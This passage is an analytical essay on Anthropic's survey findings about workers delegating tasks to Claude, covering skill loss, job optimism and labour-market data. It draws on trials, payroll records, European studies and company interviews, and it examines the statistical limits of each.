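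Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall in capability. According to Huxiu, Anthropic could not determine whether AI had caused the changes, because the study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude and no objective test of skills. ifeng went well beyond Anthropic's claims when it told readers that AI should not take the blame and that Anthropic had overturned the idea that long use of AI harms the mind.

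The amount of use is also a poor measure of the risk. One student might spend an hour having Claude explain organic chemistry, while another spends an hour having it write her lab reports. If one gains about as much as the other loses, the average effect of an hour is close to zero. Anthropic similarly notes that overall figures can hide opposite experiences.

How people used Claude was more closely related to how capable they felt. Those who rated themselves as more capable tended to use Claude more for work, and to hand it tasks outright instead of working through them together. This fits the June finding that heavy delegators think well of their skills, and the cause is similarly unclear. Confident people may take on harder work and delegate parts of it, or people may gain confidence from the larger projects that AI makes possible. Either explanation could be true even if their ability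 to work without AI has declined.

The timing could also account for much of the fall among 18- to 24-year-olds. Many young people start a course or a first job in September, and beginners have good reason to feel less capable than they did in March. A comparison group of the same age who don't use AI would show how much of the fall is due to timing.

Also, 72% of the March participants did not take part in September. The scores compare the same 624 people at both times, so the fall didn't come from a change in who answered. But people who stayed may have changed differently from those who left. If people who felt AI was making them worse at their jobs had quit Claude by September, the real fall would be larger. ifeng adds that Anthropic wrote its own questionnaire, and that answers to the questions within each measure were only moderately consistent, as measured by Cronbach's alpha (0.60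 to 0.69).

### A trial with software developers

To find out whether people can do less without AI, researchers have to take it away and test them. Shen and Tamkin did this in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on its fellows programme, so some of the best evidence for the worry about skill loss comes from the company.

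The 52 developers in the study used Python, a common programming language, at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that run several jobs at once. After a short warm-up without AI, they had 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio: a timer that keeps printing the seconds while other functions run, and a tool that retrieves records and handles missing ones.

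Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had access to their code and would write a complete, correct answer if they asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading Trio code, and finding bugs in it. They knew the quiz was coming, but Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could.

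Anthropic's summary gives average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without it. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Each group had only 26 people, and Shen and Tamkin's effect size implies a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. AI very likely reduced learning, but the reduction could have been anywhere from slight to severe.

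Developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. They saved little time partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help more developers finish, since everyone who had it completed both programs, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on the questions about finding bugs. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. This is a problem for anyone who plans to have AI write code but still check it themselves, because the developers who used AI got less practice at finding and fixing errors.

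Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experience was not enough to prevent the gap.

#### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted developers in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
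|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

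The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers who had no AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%, so the whole loss seems to have come from that half of the group.

Anthropic says this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause, so it can't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who grasped Trio quickly may have been more inclined to ask about its concepts, while those who were lost may have kept asking the assistant to fix their code. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. A second trial could test whether asking for explanations helps by randomly telling some users to ask for them and others just to take the code.

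The top row shows that people can delegate a task and still learn from it. Those two developers had the assistant write their code, as did the four who scored 39%, but then asked it questions about what it had written. They took about four and a half minutes longer than the full delegators. Many workers with deadlines will reasonably decide not to spend that extra time learning from a delegated task.

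#### How far the trial applies to people at work

The developers with AI in the trial learned less of a new skill, but nobody lost a skill they already had, so the trial didn't strictly measure erosion. Those developers are more like a new graduate who has Claude prepare every balance sheet from the first week, and who may never acquire the skill, than an experienced accountant who has Claude format one and can safely stop practising. This fits the larger share of young people who described skills in decline, though some of them may be describing skills they never fully had.

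Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz minutes after the task, so the results don't show whether the gap would last. Someone who started with the assistant might catch up after a year of using Trio every day. The assistant was also far less capable than current agents and left people more of the work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because people no longer have to think through a question before they get an answer.

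Developers at work do report learning with AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) describes a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work previously beyond their reach. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers still have to judge it. The trial's bug-finding results suggest that people who use AI to work beyond their own expertise are the least able to judge the result.

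### Evidence from students

Education researchers have run many more tests of this kind. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford SCALE review published in November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that 52 of the 1,686 papers on AI in education in their collection offered strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 described experiments or close substitutes, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard.

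The review separates using AI to produce work from using it to learn. Students generally did better when they used it to learn, although neither use helped consistently. In a Canadian study, beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the coding task but showed limited understanding of the solutions. In a Brazilian study, undergraduates finished a presentation sooner with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts.

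By contrast, American college students in two studies used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material and did better on later tests taken without AI. Some studies still found gains three days to a week later. So using a chatbot doesn't in itself prevent learning, and Anthropic's 68% could include many people who really have learned more.

One study in the review comes closer to everyday behaviour because nobody told the students how to use AI. It examined an online maths platform where some practice problems were easy to paste into a chatbot and others relied on graphs that were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the problems they could paste than on the ones with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the pasteable problems relative to the graph problems, most likely because they had skipped the practice.

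People's reports of their own learning are only partly reliable. The review found that students often enjoyed working with AI more, or found it less effort, without learning any more. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, however, the developers without AI said they had learned more and did score higher on the quiz. A good many of the 68% of survey respondents who report learning more could easily be mistaking ease for progress.

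Most of the new studies took place in universities, and delegating work is less worrying for working adults than for students in one way and more worrying in another. Students write essays only to learn from them, whereas a company that needs a report gets it whether or not the worker learns anything. A worker who delegates may therefore lose some learning and still have made a sensible choice. But most workers don't take exams that reveal what they can't do, as students do, so their lost skills may be harder to notice.

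### Ten minutes of help

Even brief use of AI can make people perform worse without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants performed better while they had AI. When the researchers took it away after about ten minutes, participants did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

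People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so this can't be erosion in the usual sense. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers lead people to expect more of the same and then stop working through problems themselves. If they are right, some of what looks like lost skill is lost patience, which might return after an afternoon without AI. The trials don't show what happens after months of daily use, when a habit of giving up early could reduce practice and eventually erode skills.

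For someone who delegates work to Claude, the result matters most when Claude fails. A manager who has spent the morning getting instant answers may be slightly more inclined to give up on fixing a contract that Claude got wrong.

### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of an established skill declining comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced image-recognition software, unrelated to chatbots, that marks suspected polyps on the live video. After that, the doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date.

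Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but 19 doctors over six months is weak evidence for a general rule. It is unclear whether the doctors had become worse at recognising adenomas or were watching less closely because they were used to the software pointing them out. As with the ten-minute trials, a lapse in attention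 would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The study suggests that long experience may not protect the skills of working adults who delegate, but the comparison with Claude is loose. The doctors still carried out every procedure themselves, with software assistance, whereas someone who has Claude write all their reports no longer practices writing them, so their skills may decline further. They may also need those skills less, because a clumsy paragraph does less harm than a missed adenoma and few people have to write a report when Claude is unavailable.

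The clinics had records of how well people performed on days without AI, which Anthropic's surveys lack. An employer could collect similar data by having staff occasionally do a task without Claude and tracking their mistakes over a year. However, these tasks would also give staff some practice, which might slow the skill erosion the employer was trying to measure.

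## Why are the heaviest delegators the most optimistic about their jobs?

Anthropic asked respondents to the June survey how they expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. On all six, people with higher automation shares were more likely to expect a positive effect. The link was strongest for pay and for finding a new job.

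The heaviest delegators gave higher estimates than other respondents of the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own, both today and a year from now. Their optimism is surprising because someone who thinks AI could do most of their job might be expected to worry about losing it.

Free Press Journal wrongly summarised the finding as "Heavy AI users remained optimistic about job security". A high automation share doesn't mean heavy use. The mistake matters because other surveys suggest that people who use AI for more hours are more afraid of losing their jobs.

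### What the regression shows

For each of the six aspects, Anthropic fitted a straight line:

*y* = *α* + *βz*

Here *y* is 1 if a person expects AI to have a positive effect and 0 if not, and *z* is how many standard deviations the person's automation share is above or below the average. The coefficient *β* is the rise in the share of people expecting a positive effect for each extra standard deviation of automation share.

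Anthropic plots the six coefficients but doesn't state their sizes in the main text. In the gender comparison, a gap of 7.3 percentage points equals 0.33 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 22 points. Suppose 40% of people with an average automation share expect AI to raise their pay, and *β* is 3 points. Then 43% of people whose share is 22 points above average would expect it. Anthropic could call these delegators "the most optimistic" even though most of them don't expect AI to raise their pay, and it could use the same phrase if the gap were five times as large.

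The regression also groups people who expect no effect with people who expect harm. Suppose that among light delegators 40% expect AI to help their job security, 50% expect no change and 10% expect harm, while among heavy delegators the figures are 50%, 25% and 25%. Heavy delegators are then 10 points more likely to be optimistic, but also 15 points more likely to be pessimistic. The coefficient would show only the difference in optimism. Running the same regression on negative expectations would show whether heavy delegators are more positive about AI or just less likely to expect no change.

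#### How much noise hides

The standard error of a person's automation share can be as high as 22 percentage points with five sessions and 11 with twenty, which tends to flatten the measured link with optimism. The standard correction divides the measured slope by the fraction of the variance that isn't noise:

true slope = measured slope ÷ (1 − noise variance ÷ total variance)

If every respondent had 20 sessions, noise would make up at most about a quarter of the variance (11² ÷ 22²), and the true slope could be up to a third steeper than the measured one. With ten sessions each, noise could make up half the variance, and the true slope could be about twice as steep. With five sessions each, chance alone would produce the whole observed spread if everyone delegated half the time, so respondents must either differ in their habits or have had more sessions.

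Noise of this kind is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the link between delegation and optimism. But it has no bearing on what causes the link, since it would hide a misleading association as much as a causal one.

### How many people expect to lose their jobs?

Anthropic separately asked how likely people were, within 12 months, to lose a job they wanted to keep. About 10% of respondents rated this as likely or very likely for themselves. When asked to explain their forecast in their own words, 38% of that group blamed AI. That is about 4% of all respondents, or roughly 370 people if the whole linked sample answered.

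Anthropic notes that the share of respondents who think they are likely to lose their jobs, 10%, is slightly below the rate at which Americans lose their jobs in a year, but that its respondents are mostly knowledge workers in stable employment, so they may still be unusually worried. The comparison is loose, because the share of people who think job loss is likely differs from the average risk. If everyone had a 10% chance of losing their job, nobody should call it likely. If "likely" means a chance above 60%, the worried tenth alone adds at least 6 points to the average risk. If the other nine tenths put their own risk at 5%, the average is at least 10.5%. Respondents may therefore be somewhat more worried than they appear from the 10% alone.

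They were more worried about other people. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within the year. Even if everyone else had put the chance at zero, the average forecast for junior colleagues would be at least 20%. Early-career workers were themselves the most concerned about job loss, so the worry doesn't come only from senior people underrating their juniors. Respondents in lower-income countries also expected more job losses, for themselves and for others.

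Respondents seemed to think their jobs were more likely to change than to be lost, and more than a third expected their responsibilities to change significantly. The survey divided the share of a person's tasks that AI could do into five bands. Close to six in ten respondents expected their share to rise by at least one band within a year, and over a third thought AI would then be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks.

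People in jobs as different as software engineering and construction management started from different levels but expected AI to advance by a similar amount in their own fields. Starting estimates of the share AI could do were about 10 percentage points lower among people with at least 15 years of work experience than among those in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named judgment and understanding context. Experienced workers were especially likely to add building trust and managing people.

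Experienced workers have an obvious reason to be confident about their jobs, since they think AI can do less of their work. That reason doesn't explain the optimism of heavy delegators, who think AI can do more of theirs.

Anthropic introduces the link between delegation and optimism by asking whether people who automate more are also more worried about losing work. It answers with the six expectations about AI's effects, and its main text doesn't break down the 10% by automation share. A heavy delegator could expect AI to raise her pay and still think she is likely to lose her job, for instance because her employer is short of money. Anthropic has the answers to both questions, so it could easily check how often this happens.

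### Do enthusiasts just delegate more?

People who like AI may both hand it more work and expect more good from it. In that case delegation wouldn't cause the optimism, so persuading a sceptic to delegate more wouldn't make them more optimistic about their job.

Anthropic says it can't entirely rule this out, but its estimates hardly changed when it added the age of each person's Claude account to the regression, on the grounds that early adopters tend to be enthusiasts. This is decent evidence that the finding doesn't come from a difference between early and late adopters. It tells us less about enthusiasm itself, because two people can join in the same week, one out of excitement about AI and the other because a client insisted.

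A small model shows how weak the check could be. Suppose enthusiasm produces the entire link and delegation has no effect at all. Let *ρ* be the correlation between enthusiasm and account age, and *δ* the correlation between enthusiasm and automation share. If account age is related to delegation and optimism only through enthusiasm, then controlling for it leaves this fraction of the original coefficient:

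(1 − *ρ*²) ÷ (1 − *δ*²*ρ*²)

With *ρ* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.5, the coefficient would fall only to 93% of its original size. It would barely change, as Anthropic found, even though enthusiasm explained all of it. The check would work only if account age predicted enthusiasm very well. With *ρ* = 0.8 and the same *δ*, the coefficient would fall to 43%.

Account age was also an unlikely explanation from the start, because the March edition had found that long-term users of Claude.ai were less likely than newcomers to give an instruction and just take the result. If early adopters were enthusiasts and enthusiasts delegated more, older accounts would show more delegation.

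A direct question would be a much better control. Anthropic could ask people how they felt about AI when they first signed up, although memory would bias the answers, or ask new users now and compare their answers with their expectations a year later. It could also encourage a randomly chosen group of users to hand over whole tasks for a month and see whether their expectations changed.

### Do delegators benefit more?

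Anthropic also suggests that people who delegate more already get more out of AI and reasonably expect this to continue. For example, a bookkeeper who hands her monthly invoices to AI and takes on two more clients has good reason to expect higher pay.

In support, Anthropic cites the large majorities of respondents who report gains in speed, scope and quality. But those majorities are for the whole sample, and the explanation requires heavy delegators to report more gains than light ones. The closest evidence is that heavy delegators more often say AI has made their skills more valuable. That fits the explanation, but it may reflect the same optimism, since people who think their skills are worth more would also expect better pay and an easier job search.

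Who keeps the benefit also matters. In about a quarter of the interviews in Anthropic's study of 81,000 users, people indicated who gained from the extra productivity. Most named themselves, but 10% said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. About 80% of senior professionals said they personally benefited, compared with 60% of early-career workers.

The optimism in the June survey may come mainly from people who own what Claude produces, if those people also delegate a lot. A freelancer who finishes a website in five days instead of three months can take on another client, while an employee may just be given another website to build. In the 81,000-user study, people in management occupations described the largest productivity gains of any occupational group, and most of them were entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business.

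### Do delegators have safer jobs?

Delegating a whole task is easier for people who decide what the task is. A manager can have Claude write a budget summary and accept the result, while the manager's assistant may have to follow a template and answer for every line. The manager probably has more savings, more contacts and a better chance of finding another job. Delegation would then reflect a strong position rather than cause it.

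The June sample contains many managers, so this could account for a good part of the result. Anthropic adjusted for occupation when it compared men and women, but for job expectations it mentions adjusting only for account age in the main text. Comparing people with the same occupation, similar experience and the same employment status would test this explanation fairly well.

Other differences between respondents seem less likely to explain the link. If women, who automate less than men, are also less optimistic, gender could create a small part of it. Women are only 12% of the sample, so even if they were 10 percentage points less likely than men to expect a benefit, this would add only about a third of a point to the coefficient. Country differences may instead hide a link between delegation and confidence. Anthropic has found that people in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated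 ways, and in the June survey they were more worried about job loss.

Enthusiasm and safer jobs seem at least as likely to explain the optimism as any effect of delegation itself. All three could also apply to the same person. For example, a founder who can't be fired might love AI, delegate a lot, and earn more as a result.

### Larger speed-ups go with more worry

The interviews with 81,000 users suggest that people who benefit from AI don't necessarily feel safe. A fifth of the interviewees voiced concern about economic displacement. Anthropic had Claude rate from each interview how AI had changed the speed of the person's work, on a scale from 1 (much slower) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much faster). A separate classifier flagged statements that AI was already replacing the person's role or was likely to do so soon.

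The relationship between how much AI sped up people's work and how threatened they felt was U-shaped. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to feel threatened than those whose pace it hadn't changed. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their own work but feared that its spread would leave them with fewer commissions. Among everyone else, the sense of threat rose steadily with the speed-up.

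Fear also rose with what Anthropic calls "observed exposure", the percentage of a job's tasks for which people already use Claude. For each 10-point increase in exposure, the share of people who felt threatened was 1.3 percentage points higher. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

The two studies measured different things, which may be why these results look like the opposite of the June finding. A speed-up can come from close collaboration as well as from delegation. For example, a lawyer who argues through a contract with Claude might finish in one hour instead of four without automating any of the work. The interview study also measured how many people expressed a fear, while the June regression measured how many expected a benefit. One market researcher did both, telling Anthropic's interviewer that AI had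 no doubt improved their capability but that "in the future AI may replace my work".

The June data are better in one respect, because respondents answered direct questions about their prospects, and Anthropic matched their answers to actual usage. In the interviews, Claude inferred the speed-up, the fear and often the occupation from whatever people happened to say. Someone who talked at length about how fast AI had become may simply have had more to say about its consequences, including the bad ones. Anthropic wants structured surveys to confirm the pattern.

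#### An independent survey

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), by economists with no stated tie to Anthropic, reports a similar pattern for how much workers use AI. The economists ran a structured survey of 25,146 people working in the US, in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years.

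The average estimate of the risk was 20%. People who used AI at work put it at 25%, and people who didn't put it at 18%. Among users, each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even when Hartley and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Someone who used AI for 30 hours a week would therefore put the risk about 8 points higher than someone who used it for the median five hours.

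Fear also varied with what people used AI for. People with above-median fear more often used it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Nearly half of the less fearful group used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful group. Hartley and colleagues think people learn how well AI could replace them by using it. A programmer who watches it write working code sees it do the core of the job, while a sales manager who uses it to tidy an email sees it only as a useful aid.

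This is the strongest evidence against the simple explanation that contact with AI makes people confident. It doesn't refute the June result, because hours of use and the share of sessions delegated can vary independently. But people who hand Claude whole tasks also see what it can do alone, and if seeing that makes people afraid, at least some heavy delegators should be afraid too. They may be both afraid and hopeful, which the June regression can't detect, or their stronger positions may outweigh the fear.

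The 20% average risk and Anthropic's 4% conflict less than they seem to. If 100 people each put their chance of losing their job to AI at 20%, the average is 20%, but none of them thinks it likely. Anthropic's 4% is more comparable to the 10% of AI users in the survey by Hartley and colleagues who put the risk above 50%. Those users were estimating their risk over two years instead of one, which would explain much of the remaining difference.

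### Expectations about unemployment

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

Staff and the public disagreed widely about what AI can do. Some 91% of staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it had cut the time a task took by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of the public. But in both groups, expecting AI to do more of one's own job went with expecting higher unemployment, by about the same amount. The two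 groups seem to reason similarly about jobs and to differ mainly in how capable they think AI will be.

Heavy delegators in the June survey expected AI to do more of their work. They may well expect higher unemployment too, but two correlations don't guarantee a third. If expected AI ability had a correlation of 0.3 with both delegation and expected unemployment, the correlation between delegation and expected unemployment could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. Measuring it would require asking the same people about both.

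Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also draws on the August survey, using an economic model to turn respondents' views on AI's abilities, its adoption and the ease of changing occupation into figures for 2030. The typical American's answers imply an unemployment rate of around 5%, with national output 10% higher than it would be without AI. The 5% is the model's output rather than respondents' own forecast, and the model leaves out government responses and recessions, among other things. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which unemployment rises beyond the level of a typical recession and knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10%.

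### Optimism about oneself and pessimism about everyone else

Job loss was already the most common fear about AI in every US state when Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, with 64% naming it. A person can share that fear and still feel secure about their own job, and both views can be correct, because even a large rise in unemployment leaves most people employed. In one illustration from Anthropic's scenario explorer, 62.2% of all workers start in knowledge jobs, and AI displaces 2.5% of all workers by 2030. That would be several million Americans, but 96% of the knowledge workers would still be in knowledge jobs.

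The questions also cover different periods: the next 12 months in the June survey, and the years to 2030 in the August survey. A translator with plenty of work booked may reasonably expect a good year even while expecting work to decline over the longer term.

Part of the gap between people's own prospects and those of their junior colleagues may come from how the question is worded. A manager with five junior colleagues could read "a junior colleague" as any of the five. If each independently had a 17% chance of losing their job, the chance that at least one would is about 61%, which would put the manager among the third of respondents who answered above 60%. Employers can also cut junior work without dismissing anyone, and in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Respondents who see fewer juniors arriving may not distinguish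 graduates who never get an offer from junior colleagues who lose their jobs.

People also tend to judge their own prospects more favorably than others'. That could help explain why respondents worry more about colleagues than about themselves. It could help explain why heavy delegators are more optimistic than light ones only if delegating makes people overconfident or overconfident people delegate more, and either is possible. Someone who accepts Claude's work without reading it closely will notice fewer of its mistakes, and so may think better of both Claude and their own output.

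Delegators may also expect to gain while other workers lose out. Suppose an office of ten people finds that six can do all the work with AI, and the manager keeps the six who use it best and pays them more. Someone who has learned to hand whole projects to Claude has good reason to expect both a place among the six and a rise in unemployment. But if eight of the ten expect to stay, at least two are wrong, and a survey taken before the cuts can't identify them.

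This advantage may not last either. A freelance designer who delivers in half the time can earn more while rivals still work at the old speed. Once those rivals use AI equally well, clients can bargain the price down, and the designer may lose the extra income. So people who are ahead of their competitors have more reason to expect AI to raise their pay over the next year than workers as a whole do.

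## Does the labour market bear out what users expect?

About 10% of respondents to the June survey thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Employment records up to mid-2026 fit respondents' confidence about their own jobs fairly well. The records only partly fit their fears for juniors, because young people are having more trouble getting hired into jobs exposed to AI, but there is little sign that employers are dismissing them more often. The forecasts run to spring 2027, so it is too early to say whether they were right.

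### US payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They used ratings made with GPT-4 to rank occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model, then divided the occupations into five groups.

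Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

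Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job displacement.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, and total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so the 19% is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. The comparison can also count the same person twice. If each kind of job would have employed 100 young people, but five of them train as electricians instead of programmers, exposed employment is 95 and less exposed employment is 105. That is a gap of almost 10%, even though only five people chose differently and all of them have jobs.

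### Falling employment without dismissals

In the ADP data, the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, rather than because more young workers left. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others.

Suppose an industry employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, hires 25 new graduates aged 22 each year, and keeps them all. Each year 25 people turn 26 and leave the age group, so the number stays at 100. If the industry cuts its hiring to 20 a year, the group shrinks to 80 within four years. Nobody has lost a job, and everyone employed when hiring fell could truthfully have told a survey that their job was safe.

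The people affected are the five each year who don't get an offer. Anthropic asked about losing a job one wanted to keep, which can't happen to someone still looking for a first job.

Unemployment rates by occupation also leave out graduates who have never worked, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, as TechInformed reports. According to the website State of AI, the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, a result Massenkoff and McCrory call barely statistically significant. In a later update, McCrory still found no relative worsening of unemployment in the jobs Claude automates most. Fortune (2026) quotes McCrory's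 forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so some would have hired less even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

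| Adjusted for | Relative change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Pandemic over-hiring is harder to rule out. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged around the pandemic, so AI may not account for all of the later change. But by November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so their later fall was more than a correction. The gap also remains when the technology sector is excluded.

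Education is the most serious difficulty, because adjusting for it halves the estimate and leaves an interval that includes zero. If the market for graduates worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment correctly removes a false effect. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second reading. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from these data, and the paper describes its findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

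The sample is another reason for caution, because it overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys.

### Evidence from Europe

Some of the European evidence covers what employers expect, which is weaker evidence than payroll records of what they did. The Banque de France, the French central bank, asked about 7,000 firms about AI between late February and early April 2026. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

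By contrast, a survey of firms in twelve euro area countries found that manufacturing and services firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect higher employment growth (Banque de France, 2026). Firms that are already growing may be quicker to adopt AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. A firm can also expect to grow while hiring fewer people than it would have without AI.

Studies of actual employment can also disagree because they measure exposure differently. Anthropic notes that, by theoretical ratings, language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs, but people use Claude for a much smaller share. A study based on the theoretical ratings will count an office clerk as highly exposed even if nobody in the office uses AI, while one based on usage might place the same clerk in the comparison group.

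Countries also differ in how quickly firms adopt AI and how easily they can change their workforce. The European Central Bank, in *AI and the US Labour Market*, expects effects to appear earlier in the United States because it has some of the most advanced early adopters and a relatively flexible labour market. French firms in the twelve-country survey reported using AI much less than their euro area peers, and Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, found that neither firm size nor industry explains the gap. If AI were the main cause of the decline in youth hiring, a country that had adopted less of it should show a smaller decline. Testing this would require the same measure of exposure and definition of hiring in each country.

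An Irish government report also found that AI-related adjustment had come mainly through hiring and entry, according to Gizmodo. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) sees an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers but thinks that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect. It adds that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

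### Interviews at 58 companies

Payroll records don't show why an employer hired fewer people, so it helps to ask employers directly. For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

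Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. A company that now plans to grow from 100 people to 110, instead of to 130, counts as hiring less even though its headcount is rising. About a third of the reductions came from leaving posts empty after people resigned.

These answers rely on the same kind of guess as the survey's productivity gains, because a manager has to imagine how many people the company would have hired without AI. One start-up said it would have needed four times as many employees, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). That may be true, but without AI the company might instead have run out of money or never tried the project.

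Some of the specific cases are more convincing. At one company, an agent now compares documents with the approval rules, and planned hiring of reviewers has fallen by more than 90%. At another, executives use AI to query the databases themselves, so the company concluded that it didn't need junior analysts. By contrast, a law firm had its junior lawyers review AI drafts alongside senior colleagues so that they would still develop judgment.

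Nine of the companies also cut outsourcing, in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors, especially offshore ones, were affected first. Contractors in other countries do not appear in the client's headcount or in American payroll records. These findings give some support to survey respondents in lower-income countries, who expected more job losses than others did.

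All 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic chose them for variety, so "two-thirds" is not an estimate for American business. Companies that pay for Claude presumably use AI more than most. Their managers also have reasons to overstate reduced hiring, which sounds efficient, and to understate dismissals, which sound bad. The near-absence of layoffs would be more reassuring if former employees had reported it as well as current ones.

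### Anthropic's own workforce

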